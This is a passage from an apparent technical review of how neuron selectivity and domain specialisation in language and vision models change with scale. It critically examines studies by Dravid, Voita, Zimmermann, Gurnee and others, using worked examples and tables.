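Here $\bar{c}$ is the average similarity. The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight, and subtracting 3 makes the result zero for a normal distribution.

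For example, if a neuron is equally aligned with 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 1,000 and not at all with the rest, its excess kurtosis is about 95. If it were aligned with 100 tokens, the figure would be about 5, and with 300, about −1.2.

The measure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Ten forms of one word and ten unrelated words both give 95, so a high value doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic or indicate its domain. The measure also covers only the neuron's output. A neuron that detects code might make hundreds of tokens slightly more likely, and it would get a low score despite being specialised.

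In Pythia, the shared neurons are those that match neurons in OPT models of about the same size. Their mean excess kurtosis rises with model size, while the mean for the other neurons falls and stays near zero. The pattern is much the same in OPT and Qwen2.5, where shared neurons become more selective with size and the mean for the others stays close to zero.

Part of the rise could come from the vectors having more entries rather than from a change in what the neurons do. The cosine similarity of two unrelated vectors with $d$ entries is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, so a few aligned tokens stand out more when $d$ is large. Vectors have 768 entries in Pythia-160M and 5,120 in Pythia-12B. If a neuron's similarity to 10 of 50,000 tokens were 0.2 above a background like that of random vectors, its excess kurtosis would be about 0.2 in the smaller model and 7.7 in the larger one.

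The size of this effect is unclear, because real token vectors aren't random and a neuron's similarities may change as models grow. The neurons that stay near zero don't rule out the effect, because a neuron that isn't aligned with any tokens would stay near zero at any vector length.

Mean kurtosis also may not represent the typical shared neuron. In the idealised case, a neuron aligned with only one of 50,000 tokens has an excess kurtosis of nearly 50,000, so a few such neurons could raise the mean while the median stayed the same. The capacity-allocation model similarly predicts that average isolation rises with size but median isolation doesn't. Reporting the median kurtosis would help.

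### Token detectors and dead neurons

Voita and colleagues had already found signs of rising selectivity by looking at what activates a neuron instead of what it promotes. They studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, which use a function called ReLU instead of GeLU. ReLU turns every negative number into exactly zero, which clearly separates active neurons from inactive ones.

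Token detectors are neurons that respond to between one and five particular tokens. These tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations, and the neuron must be active at least 95% of the times that any of them appears. Larger models have more token detectors, with 5,351 in OPT-66B. Most detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Different layers mostly detect different tokens, so together the detectors cover more than 10,000 tokens.

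More than 80% of these neurons push the prediction away from the tokens they detect. The neuron that detects "he", for example, most strongly suppresses forms of "his". Strong suppression raises excess kurtosis just as strong promotion does, so the measure can identify these neurons too.

The results for sequences of two or three tokens are similar, with an even wider gap between small and large models. This is some evidence that larger models give neurons to rarer features, since a phrase can't be more common than the words in it. But many rare phrases, such as "on the contrary", are useful in almost any kind of writing.

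Larger OPT models also have more dead neurons, which never activate on a varied sample of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of the neurons are dead. All the dead neurons are in roughly the first half of the network, where layers deal mostly with simple patterns such as words. Voita and colleagues suggest that these patterns are few enough that many of them can have their own neurons in a large model. They acknowledge that some apparently dead neurons may respond to something too rare to appear in their sample.

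If these neurons are unused, the early layers of OPT-66B have spare capacity. But the allocation model assumes that a network always has more features than neurons, so it may fit the later layers better than the early ones.

Dead neurons also complicate the comparison between shared and other neurons in OPT. A neuron whose activation never changes can't correlate with anything, so it counts as unshared. Its output weights probably aren't aligned with any particular tokens, so its kurtosis would be near zero even though it isn't polysemantic. This is less of a problem in Pythia, because GeLU rarely outputs exactly zero.

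OPT-350M is an exception to these trends. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not selective for a few tokens as those in the other OPT models are. This is probably because it applies normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other sizes apply it before. Dravid and colleagues include OPT-350M in their counts, so the models in their OPT series differ in more than size.

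Some highly selective neurons disappear as models grow. In OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters, many neurons are active only at certain positions in the text, regardless of content. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest model together cover every position. The larger models have no neurons with this repeating pattern and seem to track position less exactly. In this case, larger models lose neurons for position, which is a general feature, but Voita and colleagues didn't test whether other model families have these neurons.

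### Selectivity in vision models

Vision models don't have a vocabulary to compare neurons with, so Dravid and colleagues use GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can read images, as a judge. They rank 50,000 generated pictures by how strongly each one activates a neuron on average. They show the judge the top 20, with maps of where in each picture the neuron is active, and ask whether a single visual feature explains all of them. The prompt allows for textures and abstract concepts that may not have an obvious name.

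At each model size, the judge evaluates five separate sets of 100 shared neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons. In OpenCLIP, a family of image encoders, the proportion of neurons judged monosemantic rises with model size among shared neurons and falls among the others. The same happens in DINOv2 and the diffusion models.

The judge labels fewer neurons monosemantic when it is given more pictures, presumably because an exception is more likely to appear. But the gap between shared and other neurons stays about the same with 2 pictures or 50, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

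To validate the judge, Dravid and colleagues test whether it can predict a neuron's response to new pictures. The judge sees the 20 pictures that activate the neuron most, then gets ten more: the next five by activation and five from the bottom half of the ranking. It tells the two groups apart with an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.50 by chance. On average, it finds about 3.5 of the five high-activation pictures, and it wrongly selects one of the others about half the time.

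This shows that the judge learns something real about the neurons, but it doesn't directly test the verdicts behind the trend. After seeing a neuron respond to both cats and cars, a judge could easily predict its response to another cat, even though the neuron is polysemantic. The validation also covers only the smallest OpenCLIP model in the series, so it doesn't show whether the judge is equally accurate for larger ones.

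Another difficulty is that a neuron's top examples can be much more uniform than the rest of what it responds to. There are 50 generated pictures for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection. If a neuron responds strongly to goldfinches and slightly less strongly to fire engines, goldfinches could easily fill all 20 top places, and the judge would then call the neuron monosemantic.

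There is evidence of a similar problem with human judges. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit (a neuron, or a channel in a convolutional network) and nine that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images activates it more. People were right about 80% of the time when the new images came from the extremes of the unit's range. In two models where Zimmermann and colleagues also tried slightly less extreme images, accuracy dropped sharply. The units that were easiest to interpret at the extremes weren't reliably the easiest with the less extreme images.

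Top examples therefore probably make neurons look more monosemantic than they are. This bias could produce the trends that Dravid and colleagues report on its own only if it got stronger with model size among shared neurons and weaker among the others.

### Human tests that found no gain with scale

Zimmermann and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether scale makes units easier to interpret, and they found that it doesn't. They tested at least 84 randomly chosen units in each of nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't help either.

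This seems to conflict with the finding that shared neurons become more selective, but the two studies cover models of very different sizes. The nine models have 6.8 to 89 million parameters, while the vision models of Dravid and colleagues have about 80 million to 5 billion. The nine also differ in architecture and training method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The human test can overstate how well people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026) repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking. These reveal almost nothing about the unit, so accuracy should have been 50%. It was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because people could rule out whichever image resembled the weakly activating ones. In the original test, ResNet-50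 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 was further above its baseline, by about 26 points compared with 23. Differences of a few points in the original scores therefore don't mean much.

Even a perfect test on random units could miss the divergence, because most units aren't shared. If a fraction $f$ of neurons is shared, and the shares judged monosemantic are $a$ among shared neurons and $b$ among the others, then the overall share is

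$$f a + (1-f)\,b$$

As the shared fraction $f$ falls with model size, shared neurons have less effect on the overall percentage of monosemantic neurons. For example, in a small vision model, 10% of neurons might be shared, with 60% of the shared neurons and 30% of the others monosemantic. If the number of shared neurons grew with model size to the power 0.6, a model with 15 times as many neurons would have a shared fraction of 3.4%. If the monosemantic percentage rose to 80% among shared neurons and fell to 28% among the others, the overall percentage would fall from 33% to about 30%. A random sample of 84 neurons would include about eight shared neurons from the small model and three from the large one, far too few to detect the rise among shared neurons.

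So an average can stay flat while two groups diverge. We can't tell whether that happened here, because Zimmermann and colleagues didn't sort their units into shared and unshared. They found large differences between units in the same model, and they published the responses for all 767 units. A useful next step would be to match these units across the nine models and compare the human scores of shared and unshared units. This would also provide a check on GPT-5.4's verdicts, which the validation so far lacks.

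According to Colin and colleagues, a 2024 follow-up by Zimmermann's group found that differences between models come mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. This fits the idea that the average depends on how several groups of units change, but it doesn't show that the hard-to-interpret units are the unshared ones.

Colin and colleagues also ran a study with 377 participants and six vision transformers. They used features from sparse autoencoder dictionaries instead of neurons, and asked people to point to where a feature was active in a new picture. Only two of the models share a design and differ mainly in size. The smaller one scored 80.3 and the larger one 86, where 50 is chance, but people's written descriptions fitted the features equally well in both. One pair is weak evidence for an effect of scale, especially since the larger model's dictionary was also twice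 as large.

In the same study, people were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, although these had the lowest score for location. This is a reason to be cautious about any judge that only assesses whether a feature looks coherent. DINOv3, whose shared neurons don't increase steadily with size, scored 79.6 for location, compared with 71 for DINOv2. A model can therefore have fairly interpretable features even if its shared neurons don't increase with size in the usual way.

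### Could matching alone produce the divergence?

Shared neurons should be more selective than the others at any model size, because a neuron with one clear feature is easier to match. Matching might also explain why their average selectivity rises with model size. The shared fraction shrinks as models grow, so if matching tends to pick the most selective neurons, the average would rise even if the overall mix of selective and unselective neurons stayed the same.

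We can see how far this explanation goes by considering the extreme case, in which the shared neurons are always the most selective ones. If selectivity follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 at every model size, and the shared fraction is $q$, then the mean selectivity of the shared neurons is $1+\ln(1/q)$. As $q$ falls from 10% to 2.1%, it rises from 3.3 to 4.9. But the mean for the other neurons also rises, from 0.74 to 0.92, because some fairly selective neurons are no longer in the shared group.

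In Pythia and the vision models, measured selectivity rises among shared neurons but falls among the others. Stricter selection may therefore contribute to the rise, but it can't explain the whole divergence. The evidence from OPT and Qwen2.5 is less decisive because the selectivity of the other neurons stays close to zero.

### What rising selectivity implies for the three accounts

Rising selectivity is evidence against the idea that larger models mainly add shared neurons for broad features, such as formal writing. Larger models could still be adding shared neurons for general features, because many of these are narrow. For example, if a larger model added neurons for "he", "however" and question marks, its shared neurons would become more selective without becoming more specialised.

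The rarer-features account also fits the trend, since a neuron for JavaScript syntax or for one kind of legal citation can be highly selective. So does the splitting account, which requires narrower neurons. If a larger model replaced the neuron for "he", "him" and "himself" with one neuron for each word, selectivity would rise, but all three new neurons would still be general. Splitting would have been hard to defend as the main process if selectivity had fallen with scale, but the observed rise can't distinguish it from the other accounts, which also allow for a rise.

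The averages also include every shared neuron at a given size, not just the added ones. Some of the rise could come from old neurons becoming cleaner, as the allocation model predicts. In the earlier example with 4,000 shared neurons in a small model and 41,800 in a large one, suppose the mean excess kurtosis rises from 5 to 10. The added neurons could still average 5 if the original 4,000 had risen to about 57. That is a large increase, but it is possible because excess kurtosis can take such extreme values.

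## Specialisation by domain

A neuron can be highly selective without specialising in a particular domain, so specialisation must be tested separately. Dravid and colleagues checked which kinds of text activate each shared neuron most strongly. In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, these texts come more often from code and mathematics than in smaller ones. This is the most direct evidence for the rarer-features account, but it supports a claim about what larger models add less directly than it appears to.

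### The test on the Pile

For each shared neuron, Dravid and colleagues take the 20 passages in the Pile's validation set that activate it most strongly. They sort the passages into their five categories of text according to the source of each document. They then pool the passages from all the shared neurons in a model and compute a ratio for each category $c$:

$$\text{ratio}(c) = \frac{\text{share of top passages from } c}{\text{share of all tokens from } c}$$

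A ratio of 1 means that a category's share of the top passages equals its share of the tokens. For example, if 5,000 shared neurons have 100,000 top passages and 30,000 of these come from code, the ratio for code is about 2.5, because code makes up 30% of the passages but only 12% of the tokens.

In Pythia, the ratios for code and mathematics rise with model size, while those for general prose and conversation fall. Qwen2.5 shows the same shift towards code and mathematics. As a control, Dravid and colleagues compute the same ratios for three random samples of 1,000 other neurons from each model. These neurons also have higher ratios for some categories than for others, but the differences stay fairly stable as models grow. The shift is therefore not common to all neurons in larger models.

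The ratio makes changes in small categories look large:

| Category | Share of tokens | Share of top passages at a ratio of 2 | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 12% | 24% | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 3% | 6% | 31.5 |
| Formal and scientific | 46% | 93% | 2.2 |
| General prose | 34% | 69% | 2.9 |
| Conversational | 4% | 8% | 24.1 |

If the ratio for mathematics rises from 1 to 2, only about 3% of top passages have changed category. The ratios also depend on each other, because their average, weighted by share of tokens, is always 1. If code and mathematics both rise from 1 to 2, the other three categories must fall to about 0.82 on average. The decline in prose and conversation is therefore partly the same finding as the rise in code and mathematics.

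The random neurons are also an imperfect control, because shared neurons become more selective as models grow and random ones don't. A very selective neuron responds to only a few tokens, so its top passages are those where these tokens are most concentrated. Code repeats the same tokens a lot, so greater selectivity alone could produce the shift towards code. Comparing shared neurons with equally selective unshared ones from the same layers would test this.

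### From shares to numbers

The ratios describe the mix of shared neurons at each model size, but the conclusion is about which neurons larger models add. A category's share can fall even when larger models add many neurons to it. For example, if a small model has 1,000 shared neurons, 40% of which respond to prose, and a large model has 10,000, 25% of which do, the number of prose neurons rises from 400 to 2,500 even though their share falls.

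The number of prose neurons would fall only if the share of prose shrank by a larger factor than the total number of shared neurons grew. Pythia-12B has about 20 times as many neurons as Pythia-160M, so with the measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7, it should have roughly 4.5 to 8 times as many shared ones. Even at the lower exponent, prose would have to drop from, say, 34% of the top passages to below 8% before the larger model had fewer prose neurons. Dravid and colleagues report that the share of prose declines but give no counts by category, so the strong reading of their claim, that larger models add specialised neurons instead of general ones, remains untested.

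The evidence fits the weak reading much better, which requires only a rising share and a growing total. If the share of code neurons doubled in Pythia while the total grew sixfold, the larger model would have twelve times as many code neurons.

Whether most of the added neurons are specialised is a separate question, and the largest model gives a fairly good estimate. In the invented example, 2,100 of the 9,000 added neurons (23%) respond to prose, close to the 25% in the large model as a whole, because most of the large model's shared neurons are additions. Code and mathematics together make up about 15% of the tokens, so their combined ratio would have to reach 3.3 for them to supply half of the top passages.

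### The specialisation of single neurons

These calculations assume that each neuron belongs to one category, but pooling the passages hides whether that is true. Suppose two models each have 1,000 shared neurons. In the first, half of the neurons have only code among their top 20 passages, and the other half have only prose. In the second, every neuron has ten passages of code and ten of prose. Pooling gives 10,000 passages of each kind for both models, so their ratios are identical, even though only the first model's neurons are each specific to one category.

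The trend with size is ambiguous in the same way. The share of code could rise from 10% to 20% because the number of pure code neurons went from 100 to 200 in every thousand, or because every neuron went from two passages of code in twenty to four. The second change would hardly count as specialisation.

A measure of how widely each neuron's activity is spread would distinguish these cases. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced one for human languages, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They run a model on text in several languages and record how often a neuron is active, meaning above zero, in each. If $p_k$ is the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron is active, then

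$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \log p'_k$$

The first step turns the fractions into shares that add up to 1, and the second computes their entropy, which is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and highest if it is equally active in all of them. The measure works in the same way for categories of text. Here it is for three invented neurons, using natural logarithms:

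| Active on code | Mathematics | Formal | Prose | Conversation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.61 |

LAPE compares rates within each category, so a large category doesn't dominate the result just because it has more text. If larger models have more specialised shared neurons, the distribution of this entropy among their shared neurons should shift towards zero.

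Tang and colleagues call a neuron language-specific if its entropy is among the lowest 1% in the model. By that rule, about 1% of neurons are language-specific at every model size, whatever the model has learned, so the published method can't show a trend across sizes. That comparison needs a fixed entropy cut-off or, better, the whole distribution of entropies.

Tang and colleagues also require a neuron to be active unusually often in at least one language. For LLaMA-2 70B, the threshold is 51.5% of tokens. That is reasonable for a neuron that responds to Chinese in general, but it would exclude a neuron for the JavaScript keyword "const", because that keyword makes up a small fraction of code. The rarer-features account is largely about neurons like the one for "const".

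Later work has found other problems with the cut-offs. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies LAPE to programming languages in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and warns that the results depend heavily on the cut-offs. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a neuron active in several languages can still count as specific to each of them if its entropy is low enough. For example, about a quarter of the neurons that Tang and colleagues found for Chinese and Japanese were the same, possibly because the two languages share characters.

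Tang and colleagues remark that neurons in larger models tend to belong to a single language rather than to two or more. This fits the rarer-features account, but they mention it only in passing, without a figure, and they didn't look at which neurons recur across models.

### What counts as code or mathematics

A neuron whose top 20 passages all come from code may still encode a general feature. Closing brackets appear in novels, patents and chat logs, but they are most common in code. If a bracket neuron responds most strongly to deeply nested brackets, all of its top passages could come from GitHub. The test would then count it as a code neuron, and its domain entropy over the same 20 passages would be zero.

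A neuron's top 20 passages can be much more uniform than the rest of its activity, as with the pictures in the vision tests. LAPE uses every activation, so its result could be very different from one based on the top passages. If the bracket neuron is active on 5% of code tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other categories, its entropy is 1.52, close to the maximum of 1.61. Neurons that look specialised in their top passages but not in their overall activity would be good candidates for general features that are strongest in code.

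The mathematics category is harder to interpret because it consists entirely of DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated exercises. These exercises contain many digits and repeat a limited set of phrases. A neuron that responds to digits or to one of those phrases could have most of its top passages in this category without having much to do with mathematical reasoning.

The test can also understate specialisation. Because it counts ArXiv and StackExchange as formal text, it can miss neurons for real proofs and for programming questions. It can miss specialisation within formal text too. If larger models replaced neurons for formal writing in general with neurons for contract law, the ratios wouldn't change, even though the neurons had become much more specialised.

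### OPT's training data

In this test, a Pythia neuron counts as shared only if it has a match in an OPT model, so the result depends on what OPT learned. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) list the parts of the Pile they used: Common Crawl, DM Mathematics, Project Gutenberg, Hacker News, OpenSubtitles, OpenWebText2, US patents and Wikipedia. They left out other parts that made training less stable or seemed unsuitable. *Dolma* (2024), which surveys the training data of several models, gives the same list.

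OPT's training data did not include GitHub, StackExchange or ArXiv. It consisted of web pages, books, news, stories and Reddit conversations, so OPT must have learned about code mostly from scattered examples, such as snippets on web pages and in online discussions.

This makes the rising share of code more surprising, and there are at least two possible explanations. Code would have been rare in OPT's training data, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models retain rare tasks better. Larger OPT models might therefore form true code neurons where smaller ones can't, as the rarer-features account predicts. Alternatively, the matched neurons might respond to brackets, indentation or unusual capitalisation, which OPT could learn from many kinds of text. They would then look like code neurons only because these patterns are so common on GitHub.

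Dravid and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by examining the OPT neuron in each pair. The matching rule has no minimum correlation, so a Pythia neuron that responds only to code could be paired with an OPT neuron that responds more broadly.

The overlap in training data poses a different problem for mathematics, because OPT and Pythia were both trained on DM Mathematics and could both develop matching neurons for its stock phrases. FreeLaw and the two PubMed collections are not on OPT's list of training data, so Pythia neurons for court rulings or medical research are less likely to have a match in OPT. The test may therefore miss much of the specialisation within formal text, the largest category.

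The Qwen2.5 result has the same dependence, because every comparison in the preprint that includes a Qwen2.5 model also includes an OPT model. Matching Pythia directly with Qwen2.5 would be a useful check.

### Equal training data and unequal loss

Greater exposure to specialised text can't explain the shift in Pythia, because models of every size had the same training data. The models also processed it in the same order, according to *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them.

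But a larger model finishes training with a lower loss, and its additional code neurons might depend on that rather than on its size. Dravid and colleagues' explanation, that scale changes how models organise what they learn, is therefore uncertain, though the description of the finished models is accurate in either case.

Researchers can use Pythia to separate size from loss because its developers saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses all 154 checkpoints of the smallest model to study how it learns to handle ambiguous words. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) evaluates models of eight sizes at 18 checkpoints each, from untrained to fully trained.

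The same kind of grid would work here. One could compare the shared neurons of the finished 410-million-parameter model with those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model at the checkpoint where it had the same loss. If the larger model already had a higher share of code neurons, size would have an effect beyond lowering the loss. If the shares were equal, the lower loss would be enough to explain the shift. Both models should be paired with the same OPT model, because in the published series both models in a pair get larger together, so it isn't clear which of them is responsible for the change.

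### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues also examine one shared neuron in detail to see whether it recognises a specialised domain well enough to be useful. They use CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions from GitHub written in Python, JavaScript, Java, Go, Ruby and PHP. About 6% of the tokens in its training data are JavaScript.

A language model first labelled neurons in Pythia-6.9B according to their top passages in the Pile. Among the shared neurons with JavaScript labels, Dravid and colleagues chose the one with the strongest average activation on those passages. This neuron is in layer 16, and they used the same rule to choose an unshared neuron from that layer for comparison. They then ranked the functions in CodeSearchNet by each neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones, up to 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the training data.

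The $F_1$ score combines the fraction of selected functions that are JavaScript with the fraction of all JavaScript functions that the neuron selected. To test whether the selected code is useful, Dravid and colleagues continued training GPT-2 on each selection and measured GPT-2's perplexity on new JavaScript. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

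| Training data for GPT-2 | $F_1$ | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Chosen by the unshared neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Chosen by the shared neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Functions labelled as JavaScript | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The shared neuron finds nearly all the JavaScript, and the data it selects is as good for training as data selected by the true labels, within the margin of error. This is strong evidence that the neuron is specialised, because a neuron for brackets or for code in general couldn't separate JavaScript from five other programming languages. Dravid and colleagues chose the neuron using only the Pile, before testing it on CodeSearchNet, so the high score isn't a result of trying many neurons on the test data.

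The difference between the two neurons looks smaller when measured by perplexity. Random code already gives about 84% of the improvement that the true labels give. The unshared neuron finds hardly any more JavaScript than random selection does, but the code it selects closes about 60% of the remaining gap. It tends to select web code, particularly PHP, which evidently helps a model learn JavaScript.

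The experiment covers only one neuron in a model of one size, so it doesn't show a trend. Pythia-160M might have a JavaScript neuron that is just as good, in which case this kind of specialisation doesn't require scale. The selection also slightly favours the shared neuron, because it was the best candidate in the whole model, while the unshared neuron had to come from the same layer.

Repeating the procedure for all six programming languages at all six Pythia sizes would turn this case study into a test of the rarer-features account. If the account is right, the best $F_1$ for each language should rise with model size, and it should reach a high level at smaller sizes for the languages that are most common in the Pile. Running the OPT partner of the JavaScript neuron on the same functions would also be useful. OPT's training data did not include GitHub, so an $F_1$ near 0.98 would suggest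 that scattered examples of a programming language are enough for a model to form a neuron for it.

### Hallucination-related neurons

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied a different kind of neuron, whose activity predicts that a model is about to give a false answer. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of feed-forward neurons are enough to predict this on general knowledge. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether the same neurons work in other domains. They found strong domain specificity, but it did not increase steadily with model size.

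Researchers asked five models 1,000 questions in each of six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and vulnerabilities in code. For each domain, they trained a simple classifier to predict errors from a small set of neurons, then tested it on all six. They measured accuracy as the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 in other domains, and this difference measures how specific the neurons are to a domain.

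| Model | Parameters | Same domain | Other domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 0.778 | 0.577 | 0.201 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.806 | 0.512 | 0.294 |
| Nemotron-Mini | 4 billion | 0.758 | 0.560 | 0.198 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.811 | 0.564 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 0.764 | 0.604 | 0.160 |

The largest model has the smallest difference, and the second smallest model has the largest difference. This is only weak evidence against a trend, because the models come from five families and cover less than a threefold range in size, while the Pythia models in the test on the Pile cover a 75-fold range. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that architecture and training matter more than size within the narrower range.

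The neurons may also be less specific to a domain than the scores imply. The tasks differ in format as well as subject (one consists of trivia questions, another of classifying the sentiment of financial statements), so a classifier could fail in a new domain because the answers take a different form. The choice of neurons is also somewhat arbitrary. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same domain with a different random seed, the two sets of neurons overlapped by an average of only 0.467 (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either). Switching the neurons off changed the rate of false answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so they seem to indicate errors rather than cause them.

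The study is still a reminder that specificity doesn't have to rise with scale for every kind of neuron. But it provides little evidence about the shared neurons in Pythia, because Vaddi and Vaddi selected neurons that predict mistakes and didn't check whether these neurons recur across models.

### Languages, code and school subjects

Another explanation for specialised neurons is that they depend on how the training text divides into domains. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) compared broad divisions, such as English and Chinese, with finer ones, such as biology and history. They studied three models further trained to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion).

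For each neuron $n$, they averaged the absolute activation over text from each domain $d$ to get $M_{d,n}$, then computed the domain's share:

$$\sigma_{d,n} = \frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'} M_{d',n}}$$

With four domains, a neuron with no preference has a share of 25% for each. Armstrong and colleagues counted neurons with a share above 60% for one domain.

Between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models passed when the domains were four groups of school and university subjects. The models did represent the subjects, because a simple classifier could identify them from the activations with over 85% accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a domain gets its own neurons only if it uses largely different tokens from the others. Chinese and code do, while questions on biology and physics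 share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

If they are right, the growing share of code among Pythia's shared neurons may not extend to domains like law or medicine. But the finding that no neuron is specific to a subject depends heavily on the use of averages. For example, a neuron could have a background activation of 0.1 everywhere but jump to 5 on the 1% of biomedical tokens that name a disease. Its average would be about 0.15 on biomedical text and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so its biomedical share would be only 33%, even though its top 20 passages would all be about diseases. Gurnee and colleagues found shared neurons for medical text in GPT-2, which suggests that the threshold misses some specialised neurons.

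The results on model size are mixed. The fraction of neurons above 60% for a language or code is 1.14% in the smallest model, 0.65% in the middle one and 0.84% in the largest, so it doesn't rise steadily with size. However, switching off domain-specific neurons has a greater effect in larger models. Armstrong and colleagues switched off the 2% of neurons most specific to each domain and measured how much the loss rose on that domain, compared with switching off random neurons. The average increase was 1.82 in the smallest model, 2.19 in the middle one and 3.37 in the largest, while the loss on other domains hardly changed.

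Chinese accounts for most of the last figure. Switching off Mistral's Chinese neurons raised its loss on Chinese by 8.58, while the average increase for its other three domains was only about 1.63. Each model size also comes from a different family, so the increase across sizes could easily reflect how Mistral learned Chinese rather than an effect of scale. The preprint still contains placeholder text, and it gives both 94% and 72% as the proportion of the maximum damage caused by removing 2% of neurons.

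Armstrong and colleagues tested the models on 150 mathematical word problems written in English. Switching off the neurons that respond mostly to code reduced accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than switching off random neurons did. These neurons can therefore be important for other tasks, so some of them may not encode specialised features at all.

A neuron can also activate mainly on one kind of text without being useful for it. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Le and Li in which neurons selected by LAPE had almost no language-specific effect. Tang and colleagues, however, found that switching off the Chinese neurons in LLaMA-2 lowered the rated quality of its Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Dravid and colleagues classify shared neurons only by the text that activates them. Switching off the "code"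 neurons at each Pythia size and measuring the loss in all five categories would show where those neurons are useful. If the damage became more concentrated on code as the models grew, the case for increasing specialisation would be much stronger.

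## Broad features that split into narrower ones

The shift towards code and mathematics doesn't show whether larger models keep the broad neurons of smaller ones, as the rarer-features account predicts, or split them into narrower ones.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate splitting with a hypothetical example about text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for any token in capitals. A larger model might have separate neurons for different uses of capitals, such as abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. Those neurons would leave little for a general capitals neuron to add. Only some of them would be specialised, because Python constants belong to one domain but abbreviations appear in almost every kind of writing.

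### Probing with fewer and fewer neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked at the effect of scale with a method called sparse probing. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict whether the input has some feature. A sparse probe can use at most $k$ neurons, and estimates the probability of the feature as

$$\hat{z} = g\Big(b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j m_j\Big), \qquad |S| \le k$$

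Here $S$ is the set of neurons the probe uses, $m_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and training sets the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$. The function $g$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

To probe for French, for example, the researchers took passages in nine languages from European Parliament proceedings and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. They trained a probe on 256 neurons from one layer, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and trained a new probe on the rest until only one neuron remained. They tested the probes on new text. If the last neuron predicts French almost as well as the 256 did, it is close to being a dedicated French neuron.

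Gurnee and colleagues studied over 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the best layer in each model. On average, larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons, but the trend varied by type of feature. It appeared for programming languages and for facts about people, such as their occupation. Concentration hardly changed with size for parts of speech and compound words like "social security". For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

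As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some seemed to split, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the gains to larger models learning rarer features, as the quantization hypothesis holds, and the apparent splits to larger models having room for finer distinctions. But they inferred splitting from the probes' scores and didn't trace any broad neuron to narrower ones in a larger model.

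The results for parts of speech are evidence against splitting as a general rule. If larger models routinely replaced broad neurons with narrower ones, a single neuron should become a worse predictor of nouns or verbs as models grow, and on average it didn't. But an average over 16 parts of speech could hide a few that split. A larger model also has more neurons to choose from, which could raise the best score even if the original neuron had disappeared. And the probes didn't measure whether the neurons recur in other models.

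### What a falling score can mean

Suppose a small model has a neuron that activates on every token in capitals and nothing else, so its $F_1$ score for that feature is 1. In a larger model, the best single neuron scores only 0.67. The following invented figures show two ways this could happen. Precision is the fraction of the neuron's activations that are on tokens in capitals, and recall is the fraction of tokens in capitals that activate it.

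| What happened in the larger model | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broad neuron survived, with or without narrower ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It split, and the best successor covers half of the capitals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
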